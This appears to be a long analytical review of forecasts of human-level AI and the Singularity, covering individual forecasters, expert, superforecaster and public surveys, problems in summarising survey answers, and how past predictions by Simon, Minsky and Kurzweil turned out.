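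Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, gives a fairly wide forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He finds it hardest to predict how research will progress when AI labour is plentiful and computing power is scarce, since it could fizzle out or become extremely fast. He also leaves some probability that he is wrong about everything.

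Alexander separates the date when AI could do these office jobs from the date when it does half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will be under ten. With his medians, AGI would arrive in 2034, but AI might not do half of these jobs until the mid-2040s.

The same distinction helps clarify where Quiggin's complaint applies. He repeated in October 2026 that people in computing mistake the pace of their own field for progress in general. This is a good objection to Kurzweil, who expects all of human life to change by 2045. It is weaker against the AI Futures Project's dates for AI research, because that work is done on computers. But it does apply to anyone who treats a date for automated research as a date for the transformation of everything else.

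### Why the dates cluster

| Author | Year made | Event | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Judgement |
| Moravec | 1988 | Computers with humanlike ability | 2010 | Brain's computing power and hardware trend |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Hardware trend and judgement |
| Moravec | 1999 | Humanlike robots | 2040 | Brain's computing power and generations of robots |
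| Kurzweil | 2005, kept in 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Brain's computing power and a guess about software |
| Kurzweil | 2005, kept in 2024 | Singularity | 2045 | Computing a billion times that of all brains (2005) |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050, later 2040 | Computation needed to train a brain |
| Roodman | 2020 | Infinite world output | 2047 | Growth equation |
| Davidson | 2023 | AGI | 2040 | Cotra's method plus automated research |
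| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Automated coder; superintelligence | 2031; 2034 | Time horizons and research taste |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Speed-up at Anthropic and several extrapolations |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, earlier 2031 | Forecasters' judgement |

Many of the dates between 2030 and 2050 come from comparing computers with brains, and exponential growth makes such dates bunch together. Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power is a thousandth of Kurzweil's, but if computing power doubles every eighteen months, that difference shifts the date by only fifteen years. Forecasters could therefore disagree widely about the brain and still expect affordable hardware to match it in the early twenty-first century. Most of them then allowed another decade or two for software, for robots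 or, in Kurzweil's case, for machines to far surpass people. Cotra estimated that much more computation would be needed, but she also counted better algorithms and rising budgets, which brought her date back into the same range.

Moravec, Kurzweil, Cotra and Davidson all used some estimate of the brain's computing power and some version of the hardware trend, so their forecasts are not independent. If brains turned out to be a poor guide to what AI needs, all of their dates would lose support. Roodman's date of 2047 is more independent because it uses economic output instead, although recent growth has fallen short of his curve.

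The leading model-based dates now fall before 2030 partly because they refer to an earlier event, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which is a far lower standard than a billion times the computing power of humanity. Both could arrive on schedule, the first in 2027 and the second in 2045, if progress after 2027 were slow enough. These forecasters also stopped comparing AI with brains once AI could do enough useful work for them to extrapolate its performance directly. The update to Davidson's model also shows that computing power and algorithms improved faster than forecasters around 2020 had expected.

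In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues thought 2027 likely. None of the above explains this change, since both forecasts were for the same event and were made only three months apart. The biggest single reason was METR's report on one company. A second report that found a smaller speed-up, or the same speed-up with a smaller contribution from AI, could move the dates back into the 2030s just as quickly.

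## Dates given by experts and the public in surveys

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues are a small group of professional AI forecasters. Since 2012, several research groups have asked hundreds or thousands of people for a date, including AI scientists, economists, skilled forecasters and members of the public.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups with very different views of the field. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which people associate with particular camps, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The research group AI Impacts later used the same term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a much higher standard.

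Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI, assuming that no major disruption held science back. They also estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of HLMI.

| Group | Answered | Even odds of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
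| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The usually quoted date of 2040 to 2050 is the range of medians across the four groups polled. The overall median is at the early end because 72 of the 170 answers came from the AGI conferences, whose participants wanted the field to return to the goal of general intelligence. The overall mean was later, at 2081, because an answer can be thousands of years in the future but not in the past. Seven people said that the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50 per cent, and 28 said that it would never reach 90 per cent. Müller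 and Bostrom left these answers out, so their median date for a 90 per cent chance, 2075, is too early to represent all the respondents.

"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" reports that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). That describes the views of participants at the AGI conferences well, but the most-cited authors gave it no more than a 50% chance.

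People who find the idea confused may not answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the first conference, refused and called the questionnaire biased. To find out whether others like him would have given later dates, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email. Only three answered, too few to settle the question. An earlier poll suggests that the choice of audience matters. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41 per cent of those who voted said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said that machines would never do so.

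### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, based in Berkeley, writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences, which gives it a much broader sample than Müller and Bostrom had. In its first survey, in 2016, 259 people answered the question about HLMI, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). In the summer of 2022, 738 people took part. For the October 2023 survey, it expanded from two conferences to five and a journal. Its staff found working addresses for 18,459 authors and offered each $50, and 2,778 (15 per cent) replied, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

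*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 survey results and compares them with those from 2016. The results of a fourth round, from December 2024, came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

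| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. In 2023, researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027.

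Their expectations for the near future changed far less. AI Impacts also asked when AI would manage particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. For the 32 tasks included in both 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved earlier by an average of one year, though eleven moved later. Of the eighteen tasks also included in 2016, researchers in 2023 gave later dates for fifteen than researchers had in 2016. A one-year change in the next steps hardly seems to justify a thirteen-year change in the final one. Some researchers may have decided that present methods would be enough, or the excitement of 2023 may have affected answers to the distant, vague question more than answers to the concrete ones.

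The newest of these answers are now two years old. They predate nearly all the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

### Tasks and occupations

The second column of dates comes from a question about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These dates should be nearly the same as those for HLMI, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. If anything, full automation should come slightly earlier, because people do many tasks that aren't part of any occupation.

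The answers to the two questions have differed by more than half a century in every round of the AI Impacts survey. No researchers contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts asked each of them only one of the questions. It assigned the questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions rather than from who answered them.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the gap between the answers to the two questions by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But both questions included the instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so deployment should not have affected the answers, though some respondents may have ignored the instruction.

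Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for the full automation of labour than for HLMI, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before people dated the full automation of labour, they had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. People who have just pictured a machine replacing a surgeon, and then one doing an even harder job, will probably give a later date than people who have only read the abstract phrase "every task". If so, the later dates come from more detailed thought, but they could still be wrong, because picturing a hard case can also lead people to underestimate general progress.

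### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asked half the participants for the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, and the other half for the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with settled beliefs would give answers on the same probability curve either way.

In 2023, respondents asked to name years for given probabilities put a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, in 2040, while those asked to give probabilities for set years put it 34 years away, in 2057. The raw answers differ in the same direction. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent asked when the chance would reach 50 per cent said in 20 years, while the median respondent asked for the chance at 20 years said 30 per cent.

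The effect went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. Perhaps people avoid giving high probabilities when asked about a particular year. Nobody knows which form of the question better reflects what researchers believe, so Grace and colleagues combine the two, and the headline date of 2047 falls between them. The thirteen-year shift is too large to come from the wording, though, because even the later of the two dates in 2023 was earlier than the combined forecast of 2022.

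The two wording effects together are large. Respondents asked for probabilities gave a median 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 40 years, but a median 10 per cent chance of full automation of labour within 50 years.

### From thousands of answers to one date

Each participant gives three points, for example a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2080. AI Impacts turns them into a date as follows:

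1. Fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gives that person's probability for every year.
2. For each year, average everyone's probabilities.
3. Find the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

Averaging the dates themselves would not give a useful forecast. When Adamczewski averaged the dates people gave for a 50% chance of full automation, the mean was about 784,000 years away because a few people had entered enormous numbers. The median was 70 years away.

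Averaging the probabilities has a milder version of the same problem. If four researchers give a 5 per cent chance by some year and a fifth gives 90 per cent, the average is 22 per cent, which none of them believes, while the median is 5 per cent. Something close to this happened with the full automation of labour, where Adamczewski found one large cluster of people near zero and another near certainty in the curves for 2080 and 2100. The average of 50 per cent in 2116 therefore reflects a split between two camps much more than the view of a typical researcher.

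The first step distorts some answers too. The type of curve AI Impacts uses can pass through any two points but not always through three. One researcher gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. Such errors nearly cancel out over the whole sample, so using a more flexible curve barely changes the result.

Adamczewski's own summary pools the two questions and takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. It gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, but he is more confident about pooling the questions, because journalists and researchers have mostly quoted the one with the earlier date. Depending on how the same survey answers are summarised, the date for a 50 per cent chance can be 2047, 2073 or 2116.

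### Researchers on an intelligence explosion

In 2023 AI Impacts gave each participant one of three questions about what might follow.

In one survey, 299 people judged how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up further progress, and in less than five years this loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast. Of these people, 29 per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about even odds, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely.

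Respondents to the second question were told to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance of a dramatic speed-up in global technology, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. For the third question, they estimated the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and the medians for the same periods were 10 and 60 per cent. The question also counted machines that were only vastly cheaper than humans, so a machine no cleverer than a good lawyer would qualify if it cost almost nothing to run, though Chalmers would not call it superintelligence.

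Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial probability. That conclusion is fair for an explosion within two years. But an 80 per cent chance that technology will advance ten times as fast within thirty years of HLMI is a forecast very similar to what the accelerating-change school calls the Singularity.

Researchers brought their forecast for HLMI forward by fourteen years, but these opinions about what it would lead to changed little. All the medians were the same in 2016, except that the chance of vastly better machines within thirty years was 50 per cent then.

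### The 2022 tournament

AI researchers know the technology but may not be especially good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, therefore invited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters to a four-month tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity. Participants argued in teams and earned rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Only some answered the AI questions, and Hadshar summarises the results in a post she wrote with the institute.

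Superforecasters and experts estimated when a single AI system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test against hostile judges, expert questions in many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90 per cent range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097.

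On another question, the superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, 20.5 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2100. The experts gave 3, 45.5 and 85 per cent, but at most fifteen of them answered.

In a questionnaire after the tournament, the institute defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly. The superforecasters gave this a 13 per cent chance of happening by 2070, and the experts 25 per cent. More people answered the questionnaire, without rewards or discussion, so the results aren't exactly comparable with the tournament's. Still, the stricter definition seems to have lowered the estimates for 2070 below those given for 2050 under the looser one.

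### The LEAP panel and its correction

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which puts new questions every month to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies.

The first results of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) originally misdescribed one of the forecasts. Panellists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The report originally gave the average expert's probability of this as 23 per cent. In fact, the panellists had forecast what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", at the end of 2030, as the best description of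 what had happened.

A panellist's forecast of the share of votes for "rapid" progress can differ from the probability she gives it. For example, she might give rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and expect 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 per cent. If she thought rapid progress impossible, she would still forecast 10 per cent.

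Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal worked out its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute corrected the text but defended the question, arguing that it can score the forecasts by counting votes in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress has been. It also pointed out that its main findings had other support.

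The new wording describes the question correctly but doesn't make the answers reliable. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster has admitted answering it as though it were about the probability of rapid progress. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23 per cent doesn't reliably measure either quantity. Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by 2030. Panellists who expected less had no suitable option, and the choice of scenarios may have biased everyone's answers towards faster progress.

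### LEAP on AI research and AGI

At the end of 2025, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters to forecast several things that might change if AI set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to rise to 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030.

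Panellists also forecast when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median dates were 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters. All these events would be rather indirect signs of an intelligence explosion. A tiny company with a huge valuation would suggest that AI can do the work of a large staff, but not that each generation of AI was arriving faster than the last.

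The panel gave its first dates for AGI in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) published them in June. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

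Panellists first gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median was 80 per cent for both experts and superforecasters. They then gave a year, assuming this would happen. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The experts' answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, not 50 per cent, because the 80 per cent chance that it happens at all must be multiplied by the 50 per cent chance that it happens by 2050 if it does. The same calculation gives 60 per cent by 2065, so the implied chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. These figures are approximate because medians from two questions don't multiply exactly. Panellists may also have allowed for a delay between when AGI arrives and when a majority admits it.

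In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a later date for AGI than AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2024, even though this AGI does not have to do physical work and can cost more than a person. The two surveys asked different people, and the requirement for agreement among the LEAP panel may account for a few years of the difference. The phrase "every occupation" may also have led respondents to think of the hardest job to automate, as in the AI Impacts surveys.

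The institute's summary gives the public's predicted date only for an earlier milestone, AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The public's median was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public also expected AI to matter less by 2040 than the other two groups did. On a scale where 8 stands for the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 for that of a millennium, such as agriculture, the public's average was 7.25, almost unchanged in nine months. Over the same period, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

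Superforecasters seem to have moved the furthest. In the 2022 tournament they expected advanced AI fourteen years later than the experts did, and in 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did, though the definitions differ. They had more to correct, because they and the public had underestimated recent progress the most (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The panel gave all its answers six months before METR's report on Anthropic, which sharply moved the AI Futures Project's dates.

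### Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can give a date and revise it as news arrives. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports that the median date for the first general AI system was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. Hadshar gives a median of 2040 for the end of October 2022, so most of the change came before ChatGPT's release that November. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed that summer still said 2060, one year earlier than those surveyed in 2016.

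The median has since moved little. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 nearly 2,000 contributors gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who follow AI closely are more likely to choose this one. They therefore react to news faster than a sample of academics would, but they are also less representative of any wider group.

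### The spread behind a median

Disagreement within each group is much larger than the widely reported differences between groups. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of researchers gave full automation by 2048 a chance of 1 per cent or less, while another quarter gave it 60 per cent or more. The thirteen-year shift of 2023 is small compared with this spread.

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the LEAP experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and about half from disagreement between experts. Their fields explain little of the disagreement, because the panel's economists, computer scientists, policy researchers and industry staff gave much the same forecasts as groups. Sarma and colleagues likewise observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

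The median date can depend heavily on who is asked. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected predictions late in 2024 from 421 people who were interested enough in AI forecasting to fill in a long optional survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives their median date for HLMI as 2030. Researchers polled by AI Impacts at almost the same time gave a median of 2042. Part of the gap comes from the definition, since the first survey counted only cognitive tasks, but much of it probably comes from who took part. Forecasters with strong records can also differ widely. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a 31 per cent chance by 2030, whereas three months earlier the tournament's superforecasters had given 1 per cent, for a differently worded event.

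AI Impacts has tried harder than most to limit this problem. Grace explains in *FAQ* that its invitations mention only "the future of AI progress", so people can't easily decide whether to take part based on their views on superintelligence. Of those who answered any question in 2023, 95 per cent reached the end. Only about a tenth said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Grace also compared those who replied with those who didn't, and found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84 per cent as likely to reply as the average. They expected HLMI sooner, so a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

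The leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the people it surveys, so their staff are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, as Portfolio notes. This gap is more serious than the earlier one because these are the people who can see how much unreleased models contribute to research.

### From AGI to the Singularity

Survey dates for AGI don't establish how soon anything like the Singularity would follow. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. They gave a 10 per cent chance that machines vastly better than humans would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. Linear interpolation between those two answers gives a 50 per cent chance about 24 years after HLMI. If HLMI arrived in 2047, that would be around 2071, well after the 2030 to 2050 period in which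 many people place the Singularity. The calculation is crude, because different people answered the two questions, but it suggests that 2047 is decades too early to quote as the researchers' date for the Singularity.

Economic forecasts show a similar gap. In the questionnaire after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 13 per cent chance by 2070, but only 3.8 per cent to a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent. Experts gave 25 and 16 per cent. In March 2026, Tetlock (2026) and his co-authors compared forecasts by academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, and American economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year, half a percentage point above the usual official forecast.

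## How past predictions turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI for almost seventy years, and enough of their dates have passed to judge their accuracy, though it is too early to check forecasts for 2047. The best-known forecasters of the 1960s expected human-level AI far too soon, while most forecasters in the early 2020s underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Simon, Minsky and a disputed quotation

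Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". This is one of the most quoted failed predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources, dates it to 1960, rather than the often-cited 1965, so its deadline was 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving machines, solving unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI.

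This is a little generous to Simon, because his claim about what machines could do still failed. The passage does show that he expected less upheaval in employment than the famous line suggests. Comparative advantage would leave people with work even if machines were better at everything, just as a surgeon who types quickly may still pay an assistant to type. In 1957, he had also predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

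Marvin Minsky, later one of the field's best-known researchers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. It wasn't, and by 1982 Minsky had changed his mind. According to the magazine American Heritage, he was then calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

An even bolder prediction attributed to Minsky may not be his. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this when he saw it in print, and in an interview published in 1997 he still called the quotation made up.

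There are good reasons to believe Minsky. The article opens with Darrach watching the robot roll down a corridor at four miles an hour, look into several rooms and push a ramp up to a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the project, said that his team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article also misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later remembered expecting AI in four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. It is therefore uncertain what Minsky believed in 1970, and it is fairer to judge him by his 1967 prediction, which he wrote himself.

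Good was similarly hopeful, though between 1962 and 1970 he moved his date from 1978 to about 1994. Others were much more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. The largest group was right that such machines would not exist by 1992 or, on most definitions, by 2022.

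After about 1973, few experts gave dates for human-level AI. A later search for published forecasts found only three from 1971 to 1992. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The common complaint that AI researchers have been promising human-level AI in twenty years ever since the 1950s fits the field's first two decades much better than the next two.

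### A database of predictions and its errors

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in a much larger set of forecasts. Two researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the prediction was a range, and if someone gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year.

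The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the forecast, with 21 of the 62 predictions by experts and 13 of the 33 by others. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had been about as far ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better at predicting the date than anyone else, and that recent forecasters were probably repeating old mistakes.

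They also found no support in their data for the popular suspicion that AI forecasters expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison between experts and others came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The spreadsheet had a column for predictions based on "expert authority", but none for whether the forecaster was an expert. The "expert authority" label, which exactly 62 predictions had, seems to have meant that the forecaster relied on expert judgement without giving further reasons. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison because they gave reasons for some predictions and not for others. The comparison also counted Hutter,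 a computer scientist, as a non-expert and Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed Minsky quotation, as an expert.

Armstrong then compared the forecasters by what they worked on:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version, has 65 predictions instead of 95 because it leaves out duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries. Among the predictions made since 2000, the median date is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This difference doesn't show which group knows more, since people who already thought AGI was near had more reason to work on it.

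AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2011, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with the ten- and twenty-year ones from 1990 and the ten-year ones from 2000. Half of these failures are ten-year forecasts and only a sixth are thirty-year forecasts. Failed forecasts should therefore tend to be shorter than the rest. If they aren't, recent forecasters have probably been choosing shorter timelines than earlier ones did, so the resemblance is no evidence that the two groups think alike.

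Compared directly, forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far away. The six made before 1980 were more optimistic. All of them put AI less than thirty years away, and thirty years was the median for the whole set. This would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

Forecasters kept putting AI about the same number of years away as the decades passed, but that doesn't by itself make them unreasonable. Someone who thinks AI has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any given year will always give it even odds of arriving within about 34 years, whether the year is 1980 or 2010.

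Two findings from 2012 still hold in the cleaned data. Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will arrive, and they don't seem to predict that it will come near the end of their own lives, since a forecaster's age has almost no correlation with how soon he or she expects it. Predictions still cluster clearly 15 to 25 years ahead among AGI researchers and futurists, but less so among other AI researchers.

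These findings apply to a narrow set of people. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 predictions come from the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who predict early dates are probably also more likely to announce them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that such biases make the median date in public statements less than a decade too early.

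The database also couldn't have shown that any forecast was too pessimistic. A forecast of AI by 2000 failed once that year had passed without it, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2100 is too late until AI arrives. All fifteen failed forecasts known in 2012 had therefore given dates that were too early, and this would have been true even if most forecasters had been far too cautious.

### How Kurzweil marked himself

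Kurzweil has published far more dated predictions than most forecasters. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", which mostly meant only a few years late. Together these make up 86 per cent of the 147.

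Other people gave Kurzweil's predictions much lower marks. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. A colleague separately recruited a second group of volunteers, who marked the same statements. Thirty-four volunteers did the same in 2020 for 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot reported the results in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

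| Markers | Year described | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The remaining predictions were partly correct, in Kurzweil's view, or too unclear for the volunteers to judge.

Much of the gap for 2009 seems to come from loose wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this as correct because people carry phones in their pockets and clip music players to their sleeves. He also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and marks this as correct because many image sensors contain stacked circuits. The science journalist John Rennie objects in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that such chips were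 still a niche product. A market survey put their expected share of the non-memory chip market at only about 6 per cent by 2015.

Kurzweil read his predictions broadly when their wording was stricter than the facts, but held critics to his exact words if the wording was vague. For example, he had predicted computer displays that project images onto the eye. Such displays existed in 2009, but few people had them, and he pointed out that he had never said they would be common.

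A prediction doesn't tell us much if it was easy to fulfil, and one sign of this is that it had already come true when the forecaster made it. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to build into clothes and surroundings. Rennie observes that if smartphones and tablets count as computers disappearing, computers had already disappeared in 2005, when some of Kurzweil's listeners were probably carrying such devices.

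The score also depends on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. If these count as two predictions, the score is 50 per cent, even though Kurzweil was right only that local roads would stay mostly the same. Kurzweil's own count of his predictions for 2009 rose from 108 to 147 during 2010, and his score fell from 94 to 86 per cent.

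Like Kurzweil, another futurist marks his own group's forecasts generously. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, he judges 66 per cent of them correct and 22 per cent essentially correct. The total of 88 per cent is almost the same as Kurzweil's.

Armstrong still thinks Kurzweil did much better than chance, because many of his predictions were quite specific. This is plausible, though nobody can calculate how often a random guess about life in 2009 would come true. Kurzweil's accuracy also varied by topic. All 34 volunteers agreed that five of his statements about 2019 were false, and all five were about virtual reality, including a convincing sense of touch. But he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

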